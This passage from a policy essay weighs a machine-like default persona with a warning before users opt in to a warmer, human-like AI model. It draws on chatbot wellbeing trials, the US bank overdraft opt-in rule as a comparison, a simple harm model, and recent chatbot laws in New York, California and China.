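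These results conflict with Kirk and colleagues' less than they seem to. In all three trials, the assigned condition made no overall difference to wellbeing. The attachment results differ, but the trials measured different things. Agreeing a little more with "I feel sad" at the end of a week is a much milder outcome than emotional dependence, and a persona could easily affect one without the other. The contrast between personas also varied across the trials. An engaging voice and a neutral voice reading ChatGPT's replies are probably more alike than a model that jokes about its childhood and one that refuses small talk.

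Sample size matters too. If sadness scores in Kirk and colleagues' trial had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 6-point effect would be about 0.2 standard deviations. The MIT and OpenAI trial could easily have missed an effect that size, because with about 327 people using each kind of voice or text, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.22 standard deviations or more. The word game trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

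Personal conversations may have had an effect in the MIT and OpenAI trial after all. Shi and colleagues, who include Fang, report on what appears to be the same 28-day study of 981 people. Participants came to prefer AI over humans for discussing personal matters, but only when their conversations turned personal. People's preferences about whom to confide in may change within a month, while loneliness may take longer to change.

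Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more human-like reported larger effects on their social lives, usually for the better. They propose that chatbots affect human relationships through anthropomorphism. If so, a plain persona could remove benefits as well as harms. But people who anthropomorphised Replika more did not score differently on the study's 18-question measure of social health. People who saw more human qualities in the word games also reported larger social effects from those, though the link was weaker. Some participants may have given high ratings to everything.

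### Does warmth help lonely people?

Kirk and colleagues estimated the effects on wellbeing precisely enough to be informative. Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models differed by 0.00 standard deviations in their effect on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by a non-significant 0.04 in their effect on social health. Warm models made people feel better than plain ones did immediately after a conversation, by 2.53 points, but this advantage faded over the month. On average, a plain default would not have made these people measurably healthier, and they would have lost little beyond some pleasant moments.

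Some experiments suggest that lonely people benefit from warmth, which averages across all users can hide. De Freitas reviews studies in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant. The last comparison is the most relevant to a machine-like default because it suggests that lonely users would lose something if their assistant became plainer. The relief came mainly from feeling heard. It was still there after a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. In a separate six-week study, college students who used a wellness companion app reported better wellbeing than those without it.

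In a less encouraging experiment, reported in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to spend two weeks doing one of three things every day: texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. De Freitas points out that these students had met their partner briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both differences would have favoured the human partner, but they don't explain why the chatbot did no better than the journal.

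These findings fit together if a warm chatbot eases loneliness for an hour without changing how lonely someone is a month later. That hour could still matter a lot to a person in crisis. In one survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from taking their own lives. Nobody can check what those users would have done without it, and they might have got the same help from a plainer chatbot that responded well to what they said. A trial that measures average wellbeing in the general population would not detect a benefit this rare, or an equally rare harm.

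Some evidence suggests that, over longer periods, companionship with AI displaces contact with people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion platform, for about a year and found that sustained use for companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The study also can't establish which came first, since people may have turned to the app because their friendships were already fading.

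The best evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from a study of ordinary assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

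The effect is small, and the participants knew they were giving up AI, which may have prompted some to make more effort with people. Their broader wellbeing did not change. But if the result is right, an assistant can make people slightly lonelier simply by being useful, because they ask it questions they would otherwise ask a colleague. A machine-like default would not prevent this, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial found the plain models just as helpful as the warm ones.

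## Does a warning before opting in inform users, or sort them?

A machine-like default will do little for vulnerable users if they are the most likely to switch it off. Supporters of the opt-in proposal hope a warning will prevent this, since it reaches users just before they switch.

To make an informed choice, users have to understand the risk, see that it could affect them, and be able to act on what they know. For a candidate who is alone at midnight after a bad interview and about to turn the warm persona back on, this means understanding, for example, that some people who talk to a warm assistant every day are sad when they lose it. She also has to see that this could happen to her, and not only to people she thinks of as lonely. Acting on that knowledge is hard if she badly wants comfort and has nobody to call.

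Therapists already work to a similar standard. According to Wallace, in *The Informed Consent Problem Nobody Is Talking About*, the American Psychological Association sets three conditions for valid consent: the patient has been given the information, is competent to receive it, and consents voluntarily. Wallace, who develops mental health software, complains that companies display a disclosure without checking whether users understand it. He wants companies to prove that users can describe the system in their own words. He would not require this of a scheduling assistant, but the requirement might apply to a general assistant in human-like mode once people start confiding in it.

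### Why the number of opt-ins can mislead

A choice sorts users when it places people with different levels of risk in different settings. If a warning informs users, it lowers opt-in most among those at high risk. If the scheme only sorts them, high-risk users opt in more often than others, and the warning doesn't change that. A warning could also deter mainly low-risk users. The table shows these possibilities for 1,000 hypothetical users, 200 of them at high risk.

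| | High-risk users who opt in | Low-risk users who opt in | Total | High-risk share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100 | 160 | 260 | 38% |
| Warning informs | 50 | 144 | 194 | 26% |
| Warning has no effect | 100 | 160 | 260 | 38% |
| Warning puts off the wrong people | 96 | 80 | 176 | 55% |

The last warning cut opt-ins by about a third, but it kept only four high-risk users out of human-like mode and put off 80 people who would probably have enjoyed the mode safely. A regulator who saw only the totals would miss this and think the last warning was the best.

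A warning may have informed people even if the figure for high-risk users who opt in stays at 100. A widower who understands that he could grow attached to a warm assistant might decide that its company is worth the risk. To distinguish him from someone who never read the warning, researchers would have to test what people understood as well as count who opted in.

### An opt-in rule for overdrafts

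The closest real case is an American rule about bank overdrafts. Before 2010, most US banks let customers spend more than they had with a debit card and charged them a fee each time. The fees were often larger than the overdraft. The legal scholar Lauren Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, cites typical figures from 2006 of a $27 fee on a $20 overdraft. For a customer who repaid the money after a week, that was equivalent to a yearly interest rate of about 7,000%:

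27 ÷ 20 × 365 ÷ 7 × 100 ≈ 7,039%

In summer 2010, a new Federal Reserve rule made this overdraft cover opt-in. A bank could charge for an overdraft on a cash machine withdrawal or one-off card purchase only if the customer had agreed in advance. Otherwise, it would usually decline the payment and charge nothing. The rule did not apply to cheques or scheduled payments such as rent. Before customers could agree, the bank had to give them a separate notice describing the service, its fees and any alternatives the bank offered.

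The rule combined a protective default with a warning, as Elgan's plan does. Regulators cited research on automatic pension enrolment as a reason to expect people to keep the default.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, later collected data from several large banks. The figures below, from its *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013), group accounts by how many payments exceeded the balance in the six months before the rule, counting both those the bank paid and those it returned.

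| Overdrafts and returned payments, January–June 2010 | Share of accounts | Opted in by December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% |
| 1–3 | 10.3% | 27.1% |
| 4–10 | 5.6% | 34.6% |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% |
| All accounts | 100% | 15.2% |

The customers who had overdrawn most were about four times as likely to opt in as those who had not overdrawn. This is clearly sorting, but it was far from complete, since more than half of the heaviest overdrafters stayed with the default. Based on these figures, the heaviest overdrafters held about 9% of the accounts that opted in, three times their share of all accounts, while about 60% of the accounts that opted in had no recent overdrafts. Similarly, most adolescents who preferred a warm chatbot were not especially anxious.

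The pattern persisted in data from 2011 and 2012. In *Data Point*, Low, Nagypál and colleagues (2017) found that 30.5% of frequent overdrafters had opted in, compared with 12.2% of other customers. They defined frequent overdrafters as customers with more than ten overdrafts or returned payments in a year. This group held 9% of accounts but paid 79% of the fees.

### What opting in cost

Bank accounts opted in to overdraft coverage paid almost $260 a year in overdraft and returned-payment fees on average, while other accounts paid just over $35, according to *Prepared remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray on the overdraft data point*. But people who overdraw often were more likely to opt in, so part of this gap would have existed anyway.

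The CFPB's 2013 study has a better comparison. Among the heaviest overdraft users, those who stayed with the default paid $453 less in fees in the second half of 2010 than in the first. Some of this drop was probably luck, since people who have had an unusually bad six months tend to do better in the next six. Fees also fell by $107 for those who opted in, so the CFPB puts the net saving from staying with the default at $347. It adds that even this could be too high, because customers who expected to overdraw more may have been more likely to opt in.

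Low and colleagues compared frequent overdrafters who had opted in with those who had not, and found them financially similar, with median credit scores of 571 and 573 and median balances of $312 and $304. The median customer who had opted in overdrew 22 times a year and paid 18 fees after refunds, while the median customer who had not opted in overdrew 18 times and paid five. At $34 each, the 13 extra fees came to $442 a year.

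Customers who had not opted in still had about 12 free card overdrafts a year. This probably happened because the bank approved a purchase when there was enough money in the account, and then another payment used up the money before the purchase cleared. The bank could not charge for such an overdraft unless the customer had opted in, so customers who had opted in were paying for many overdrafts they could have had for free.

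The American Bankers Association instead believes the high opt-in rate shows that frequent users understand overdraft services and choose to use them (ABA Banking Journal, 2017). Some probably did, since opting in can get a payment approved that the bank would otherwise decline. Low and colleagues could not measure how much that was worth to customers because their data did not include declined payments. But few people would knowingly pay $34 for something they could get free, so many who opted in probably did not understand how the fees worked.

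### Did customers make an informed choice?

Surveys that Willis cites suggest that many customers did not understand the choice. Nearly two-thirds of those who said they had opted in did so partly to avoid bouncing cheques, but the rule did not affect cheques. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but there was no such fee. In 2012, over half of the people who had paid an overdraft fee on a card purchase or cash withdrawal did not believe they had ever opted in. Some of these figures come from groups that campaign against overdraft fees. People may also forget a form they signed two years earlier, but forgetting is unlikely to explain all the results.

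Many also failed to see that the risk applied to them. Of the people who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year, 90% said they had overdrawn by mistake. Someone who never expects to overdraw has little reason to read a notice about fees. Similarly, a user who is sure she would never get attached to software might skip a warning about attachment.

Most customers could probably have acted on the information if they had understood it. According to transaction records that Willis cites, most people had a cheaper source of money on the day they overdrew, such as savings or a credit card, although frequent overdrafters had less access to credit than other customers. For a lonely user, the equivalent would be a friend to call or a plain assistant that still responded helpfully. The user may have no such friend, but a company can make sure the plain assistant is good enough.

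### How banks led customers out of the default

Willis blames the banks for much of the confusion. Banks let customers agree to overdraft cover easily, by ticking a box on a postage-paid card, pressing a button on a cash machine or saying yes to an employee standing beside it. On forms for new accounts, customers had to tick a box to either accept or decline cover, so keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it. This may be one reason new customers opted in more often than existing ones. (Willis calls agreeing to cover "opting out", because the customer leaves the default.)

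Customers who stayed with the default could also face repeated requests to opt in. Some banks kept sending letters and emails to customers who had already refused, and showed them a screen that blocked online banking until they answered. In one survey, almost half of those who opted in did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

Banks also presented the default as a loss. They began asking for consent before the rule took effect, while customers still had overdraft cover, and used slogans such as "STAY PROTECTED". One bank employee said almost everyone would agree if told that opting in would keep their account exactly as it was. An AI company could similarly offer existing users a button marked "Keep my assistant the way it is" when a machine-like default was introduced.

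Banks tried hardest with customers who overdrew often, because those customers brought in the most money. In a blog post about the article, Willis warns that companies can design the process so that the people who leave the default are those who will be worse off for it. The default then appears to protect consumers but mainly helps companies avoid stricter rules.

A bank's own behaviour seems to have had a large effect on how many customers opted in. At the two banks with the highest rates, an average of 66% of the heaviest users opted in, compared with 16% at the two with the lowest, although all four were under the same federal rule. Any differences between their customers may explain some of this fourfold gap, but probably not all of it.

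TCF National Bank is the best-documented example. In 2017 the CFPB sued it for tricking customers into overdraft cover, and alleged that about 66% of TCF's customers had opted in by mid-2014, more than triple the rate at other banks. TCF had paid some branch managers bonuses of up to $7,000 for high opt-in rates. Employees who phoned existing customers asked whether they wanted their card "to continue to work as it does today", without asking whether they would accept a $35 fee.

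TCF had also tested what made people opt in. According to the CFPB, the bank found that the less it told customers, the more likely they were to agree. Opt-in more than doubled when employees asked for it along with the compulsory terms of a new account, and most customers initialled it with everything else. The CFPB's *TCF National Bank* records that TCF later agreed to pay $25 million in restitution. According to American Banker's *CFPB orders TCF to refund consumers for overdraft charges*, the bank neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, and said another regulator had found that it "complied with the technical requirements" of the opt-in rule.

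TCF's finding is the only evidence from the overdraft case about the effect of information itself. Every bank had to give customers the notice, so nobody can compare customers who got it with customers who did not. If less information raised opt-in, more information presumably lowered it, and a clear warning before human-like mode might also lower opt-in. But we cannot tell from the CFPB's account whether frequent overdrafters responded more than others, which would show that the information helped the people most at risk.

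Willis concludes that the rule "dramatically failed" to help frequent overdrafters. That seems too harsh, since more than half of the heaviest users stayed with the default and their fees fell by hundreds of dollars. Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, found, using bank and postcode data from across the United States, that the reform made consumers better off. Both could be partly right, because the default helped the people who kept it, while banks continued to earn large fees from those who left it.

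Enforcement was also difficult. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-05* (2024) covered "phantom opt-ins", where a bank claims to have a customer's consent but cannot prove it. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to a legal library's entry for it. An AI company would also have to keep records of consent, and it would be hard to know what to record if a user got the warm persona by typing "Talk like a friend."

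### Where the comparison with banks fails

An overdraft fee is a definite loss of money that follows directly from opting in. A human-like persona has smaller, less certain effects, some of which may be welcome. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, it made people about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when the week's conversations ended, but it didn't change their average wellbeing. A rule that keeps some high-risk users out of human-like mode would therefore prevent much less measurable harm per person than the overdraft rule did.

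People also opt in to overdraft cover and warm personas for different reasons. A customer who agrees to overdraft cover is usually preparing for something she hopes won't happen. A user who switches on a warm persona wants it now and will notice it in the next reply. She is less likely than a bank customer was to be confused about what she is getting. But she could still be wrong about how she will feel after six months, since people tend to learn this only by using the assistant.

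AI companies' incentives are also less clear. Banks made money directly from the customers who overdrew most. An AI company that charges a flat monthly fee may lose money on someone who talks to its AI for five hours a day, although that user is unlikely to cancel. A company that earned money from advertising would have a stronger motive to encourage long conversations.

Willis lists four conditions under which a protective default will fail: companies oppose it, they have access to the consumer, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. Confusion may matter less here, because a persona switch is simpler than a table of overdraft fees. But people's preferences about personas change with the task, and a company that made its assistant warmer after complaints might well resist a rule to make it plainer.

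AI companies have better access to their users than banks did. A bank had to phone customers or wait for them to visit a branch, whereas an assistant is already talking to the user, often about something upsetting. It could end a plain reply to a distressed person with "A more supportive style is available in settings." Such a message would target vulnerable users more precisely than the banks' overdraft campaigns did. It might not break a rule that required only that the persona be off by default and carry a warning, so an opt-in law would need to forbid it specifically.

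### Telling people it is an AI

The most common warning about chatbots is that they are not human. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) describes a New York law that requires companion chatbots to tell users at least once every three hours that they are not a person. The reminder must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". California passed a similar law in October 2025, but it focuses more narrowly on minors. These laws require repeated reminders during use, whereas under the opt-in proposal, users would see a warning before the human-like persona appeared.

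A three-hour interval between reminders is long for most conversations. Someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes every evening would never see a reminder and would depend on whatever notice appeared at the start. An uninterrupted six-hour conversation would trigger two reminders, which may be more useful as prompts to take a break than as information.

Public health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius (University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee) and Celeste Campos-Castillo (Michigan State University) doubt that such reminders work. Like Luria, they think most users already know that a chatbot is not human, and they add in a February 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that knowing this does not prevent attachment. Laestadius makes the same point in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and warns against expecting much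 from reminders for people who deliberately seek out a chatbot.

Wallace describes a study that provides some support for this. It covered 36,070 users of Woebot, a therapy app that is open about not being human. Within three to five days, users reported a bond with it about as strong as patients report with human therapists. The researchers thought its openness seemed to help, but they could not test this because they had no comparable group using an app that concealed what it was. The result does show that people can bond quickly with a chatbot they know is a machine.

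Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could do harm. Many people confide in chatbots because they believe a machine won't judge or gossip about them. A reminder that the chatbot is a machine could encourage them to reveal more, and sharing intimate details tends to strengthen attachment. Reminders could also upset people who get comfort from a companion and are already sad that it isn't human.

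UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* reports that the researchers are most worried about isolated people. If a chatbot is someone's only companion, a reminder that it isn't human may make them feel more alone. In the worst case, it could encourage suicidal thoughts in a person who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. One young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message. The case shows that a person can have such a wish, but not that a reminder caused or worsened it. The researchers expect reminders to be less risky in less emotional conversations, and they want studies of the wording and timing.

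Their paper is an opinion piece, and its predictions are not established. The suggestion that reminders increase disclosure is particularly uncertain, because people who already know that a chatbot is a machine may not react to hearing it again. But the basic criticism is convincing: most users don't mistake a chatbot for a human, so telling them it isn't one doesn't correct a misunderstanding.

A warning before human-like mode could give users more useful information. It might read: "This style can feel like talking to a friend. Some people who use it every day miss it when they stop. It may also agree with you when you are wrong." The candidate at midnight probably doesn't know that these things could happen. The warning would also come before the conversation began, so it would be less likely to make an isolated person feel rejected than a reminder in the middle of a painful conversation.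 People still might not read it or think it applied to them.

### What the name of the button tells users

Elgan's "deception mode" label would work as a very short warning that is hard to miss. The wording has some support in research on therapy chatbots. Wallace cites a Brown University-led study that used the term "deceptive empathy" for phrases such as "I see you" and "I understand".

However, the label only tells users that they are talking to software. It doesn't mention the risks they face, which are growing attached and getting less accurate answers. A user who reads it may conclude that she is in no danger of being deceived, and opt in with more confidence.

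Because the label is also a judgement, it may deter people who only want a friendlier tone for cooking or language practice, while someone who badly wants company turns the persona on anyway. The label would then put off the wrong people, as in the last row of the table of imaginary users. The opposite could happen if vulnerable users took the label more seriously than others did. Only an experiment could settle which effect is larger.

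If the law did not set the name of the opt-in setting, companies would choose a flattering one. Banks, for example, sold overdraft cover as "Courtesy Pay", "Account Protector" and "Overdraft Privilege". An AI company would probably prefer "full personality" or "supportive mode", and a careful warning underneath might not correct the impression the name gives. A plain name such as "human-like mode", with a separate statement of the risks, would be more informative and less judgmental.

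### Asking at every use

Elgan's button has an advantage over one that requires a choice only once, because it resets at every use. A person who opted in for fun in January might be grieving by June, and the reset gives him a chance to reconsider.

The disadvantage of repeating the question is that people stop reading what they see all the time. Someone who opened an assistant five times a day would see the same button more than 1,800 times a year. TCF's customers fell into a rhythm after initialling only a few items in a row. A regular user of human-like mode would probably press the button automatically, and after a few weeks the warning would have little chance of informing her. The extra step might also lead people who wanted warmth only occasionally to give up on it, which could make the sorting worse.

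Some banks used repeated warnings more sensibly. According to the CFPB's 2013 study, they let customers agree to an overdraft for one cash withdrawal at a time, and warned them on the screen that they might have to pay a fee. The warning appeared only when the customer had a decision to make, and it concerned that withdrawal. A persona warning could similarly appear at the first opt-in, and again if the person's use changed. For example, the company could tell a user that she had spent 40 hours in human-like mode that month, up from five the month before, and ask whether she wanted to continue. The company would have to track her use, which raises privacy questions.

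### The missing trial

None of the large trials of human-like assistants gave people both a default they could change and a warning before they changed it. Kirk and colleagues' participants, for example, could not switch personas. Research on the ethics of these tools also includes few experiments. Of the 101 articles on therapy chatbots covered by *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, only about one in nine used empirical methods such as surveys.

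A useful trial would randomly assign the default and the warning separately, which requires four groups:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like default | The usual arrangement, with a button for the plain persona | A warning at first use, with the same button |
| Machine-like default | A button for human-like mode | A warning before human-like mode starts |

Comparing the two groups in the bottom row would show how the warning affects opt-in, and comparing the two in the left-hand column would show the effect of the default without a warning.

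The researchers would have to measure risk before assigning anyone to a group. They could ask about loneliness, anxiety, past use of companion apps and how much each person wanted an AI companion. If they measured it afterwards, the persona might have changed the answers, because people who use a warm assistant for a month become more interested in AI companionship.

Next, they would test comprehension with more than a tick beside "I understand". Participants could explain the risk in their own words, as Wallace suggests, and then estimate how likely it was to happen to them and to an average user. Someone who described the risk correctly but thought it applied only to other people would be only partly informed. Repeating the questions a month later would show how much people remembered.

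Opt-in figures would need to count more than button clicks. A user who typed a request for a friendlier tone, or moved to a companion app after reading the warning, should not count as having kept the plain persona. The researchers would then measure final attachment for everyone in each assigned group, including those who had switched. If they compared only people who used human-like mode with people who did not, they would have the same problem as the CFPB, because the people who opted in were already different.

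Suppose the warning lowers opt-in from 50% to 40% among high-risk users and from 20% to 18% among the rest. If one participant in five were at high risk, researchers would need about 3,500 people in each of the two machine-like groups to have a good chance of detecting that the drop is larger among high-risk users. They would need about 2,000 in each group if they recruited equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk people.

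An effect of the warning on attachment would be much harder to detect. If the warning persuades 10 in every 100 high-risk users to keep the plain persona, and each of them ends up six points less sad, the group's average falls by only 0.6 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the trial would need about 39,000 high-risk users in each group to detect that. A default that kept an extra 60 in every 100 users on the plain persona would lower the average by 3.6 points, which would take only about 1,100 users per group to detect. University researchers could therefore test whether a warning informs people and changes who opts in, but they would probably need an AI company's help to test whether it reduces attachment.

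## Would an opt-in rule lower total harm, and who should control the setting?

An opt-in rule could leave most of the harm in place even if few people opt in, because those few may be the users a human-like persona harms most. A simple model can illustrate how much total harm depends on who opts in, but it can't forecast that harm because its inputs are invented or borrowed from studies of other things.

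### A model of who gets protected

Suppose a share s of users would opt in to human-like mode, and a human-like persona harms them r times as often as it harms everyone else. Call the risk to everyone else h. When all users have a human-like persona, the average harm per user is:

(1 − s) × h + s × r × h

The part before the plus sign falls on users who would keep a machine-like default, and the rest falls on users who would opt in. If the plain persona does no harm, an opt-in rule removes the harm to those who keep the default and leaves the rest unchanged. Dividing the harm removed by the total gives:

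fraction of harm avoided = (1 − s) ÷ [(1 − s) + s × r]

| Share who opt in | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 64% | 47% |
| 30% | 70% | 54% | 32% | 19% |
| 60% | 40% | 25% | 12% | 6% |

With r = 5, a default that 70% of users kept would prevent only 32% of the harm. The bottom row is plausible, since about 60% of the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred the relational chatbot, though fewer would probably switch to it.

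Nobody has measured r. It compares how the same human-like persona affects both groups, so a company could not calculate it by comparing users in the two settings after the rule began. Earlier cases give a rough idea of r. Heavy overdrafting was about four and a half times as common among bank accounts that opted in as among the rest. By the bell-curve estimate, high anxiety was nearly three times as common among adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot as among those who preferred the transparent one.

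If only high-risk people could come to harm, r would equal ratios like these. It would be lower if low-risk people sometimes came to harm too, and higher if the high-risk people who opted in were more vulnerable than those who didn't. An r of 5 is therefore fairly pessimistic but not extreme.

Converting percentages into numbers of people requires an average risk. The table below uses 1 in 23, the rate at which warm models produced extra cases of the "dependency profile" in Kirk and colleagues' trial, as a placeholder for any harm that matters. At that rate, there would be about 43,500 cases per million users if everyone had a human-like persona.

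| Per million users, with r = 5 | 10% opt in | 30% opt in |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the rule avoids | 28,000 | 13,800 |
| Risk to each user who opts in | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| Added risk per opted-in user that would cancel the gain | 28 points | 4.6 points |

The last row matters because human-like mode might differ from today's default. A company now has to choose one persona for both people who want sympathy and people who want a spreadsheet formula. Under an opt-in rule, it could design human-like mode entirely for people who had asked for warmth, and it might feel freer to do so because those users had read a warning.

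If 10% of users opted in, the mode would have to raise their risk from 15.5% to about 43.5% before the rule stopped reducing total harm. That increase is far larger than any effect Kirk and colleagues measured. If 30% opted in, a rise from 9.9% to 14.5% would be enough. A company could plausibly cause that with a better memory for personal details or messages that made users feel guilty for leaving. The model assumes that the plain persona removes all of the harm. If it removed half, the gains and the increases needed to break even would both halve.

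### Users who leave, and users who lose something

Some people who want a human-like persona may move to a companion app instead of opting in. Suppose one in five does, and the app raises their risk by 20 percentage points. If 10% of users want that persona, 20,000 leave, causing 4,000 extra cases, and the rule still prevents about 24,000 cases overall. If 30% want it, 60,000 leave, causing 12,000 extra cases, and the rule prevents only about 1,800 overall.

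China provides the nearest real example. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the country's two largest assistants, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, stopped offering user-built personas when a new national rule took effect on 15 July 2026. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them had built personas. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns.

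Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated the same day, said only that the app "may" require age verification. In most cases, a user or guardian had to turn on its mode for minors, which leaves just four tutor-like characters. So a 15-year-old who followed ByteDance's suggestion and didn't mention her age could have ended up with a more human-like product than the one she had left. Smaller companion apps also kept running. The example shows that a rule can push users towards companion apps, but not how often, because Just Security doesn't say how many people moved.

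An opt-in rule should cause less migration than this, because users could still turn on the warm persona in the same assistant, which Doubao's users could not do. Migration is more likely among users who can't change the setting, such as a teenager whose guardian says no.

The model also leaves out what people lose when they keep a persona plainer than they would like. The rule prevents one case of harm for every 32 people who stay on the plain persona if 10% opt in, and one for every 51 if 30% do. At 10%, it therefore does more good than harm only if one case of harm is worse than 32 people each going without warmth.

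That would be a good trade if a typical case meant losing touch with friends for a year, and probably a bad one if it meant feeling a little sadder on Friday afternoons. For most people the loss seems small, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to like the plain models more over the month. But we can't infer much from averages about an isolated person who got comfort from a warm assistant and never found the switch. Even China's internet regulator acknowledged benefits in education and elderly care when it announced its rules, according to CGTN (2026).

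### Users, guardians or an age estimate

An adult who controls the setting bears the risk of her own choice, and she knows better than anyone else whether she wants company or help with a task. This arrangement is the easiest to defend, but it is also the one that allows sorting, because vulnerable adults can choose the riskier persona with only the warning to deter them.

Giving control to a guardian, as ARI proposes for minors, separates the two roles. Guardians might switch the persona on for many of the adolescents the rule is meant to protect, since over half of the parents in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred the relational chatbot for their own child. But if only a parent can change the setting, it stays at its default when no parent gets involved. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have worse family relationships. If their parents are therefore less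 likely to set up a linked account, the persona would be most likely to stay off for some of the adolescents most at risk, as long as they hadn't lied about their age.

A company can also control the setting by estimating who is a child. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) announced a teenage version that users are put into automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. There, ChatGPT is not supposed to talk romantically, make teenagers emotionally dependent on it or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. It reminds teenagers to take breaks and regularly identifies itself as AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* adds that ChatGPT should not call itself a friend.

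These rules overlap considerably with ARI's four components. They allow ordinary courtesy, and the announcement does not mention a ban on "I". Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to "kind of develop a relationship" with the model.

This is not an opt-in scheme, though, because a teenager gets the ordinary persona by being classed as an adult. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and manage some other settings, but OpenAI describes no control that would let the persona claim to have feelings again.

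*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in October that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, had tested the teenage version, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk. The group judged the whole product, so its verdict doesn't by itself show that the limits on human-likeness failed.

Age estimation also misclassifies some adults. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its software identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The teenage version would then have 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of its users would be there by mistake, while 10,000 minors would keep the ordinary persona. These error rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever adults greatly outnumber minors.

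Adults whom OpenAI misclassifies as teenagers can leave the teenage version of ChatGPT by verifying their age, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. In some countries they can use a government ID. For these adults, the teenage version works like a machine-like default, but leaving it is much harder than pressing Elgan's button.

### What the law now requires

LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that twelve US states had passed chatbot laws by July 2026. These laws share a structure, according to IAPP (2026). They set a few rules for all users, usually requiring disclosure that the chatbot is AI and a proper response to talk of self-harm. They add protections for minors, including limits on some human-like behaviour. Adults mostly get reminders that the chatbot is AI. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot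 Laws* reports that five of the states, including Colorado and New York, require these reminders every three hours for users of any age.

New York has since come closest to setting a default persona by law. Its governor signed a second chatbot law on 28 October, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars companies from offering certain "unsafe" features until they have determined that the user is not a minor. These features include suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions, implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, giving "personal opinions", and flattery. A company that breaks the law could pay up to $25,000 per violation.

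Every New Yorker therefore starts with a fairly machine-like assistant, and unlocks a more human-like one by proving their age instead of clicking a button and seeing a warning. The law has no exception for parental consent, so a mother could not authorise a warmer chatbot for her 16-year-old.

Some of the New York law's wording is hard to apply. Suppose the user in the opening example, who asked whether to email after a bad interview, is 17. The human-like reply "I hate that this happened to you" would probably break the law because it claims an emotion. "I think you should write tonight" is less clear, because it could count as a personal opinion or as advice. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

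The New York State Senate's first draft, from January, would also have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I", "my" or "me". The final law omits this ban, which no trial of trust or attachment clearly supports. The law is still broad. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The final law keeps those words in its definition, with exceptions for customer service and some specialised tools.

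California signed its own law, Adam's Law, on 10 September, and most of it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or giving praise out of proportion to the context. "Companion chatbot" probably covers some general assistants as well, because the definition depends on what a system can do and not on how a company markets it, as the lawyers Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026).

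For children, Adam's Law requires chatbots to start with memory of past conversations and push notifications switched off, and with limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults. Parents cannot change the law's limits on chatbots claiming to have feelings, such as fondness for the child.

The law can also affect adults, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone. An adult in California could then have an assistant that never claims to have feelings because the company chose not to check their age.

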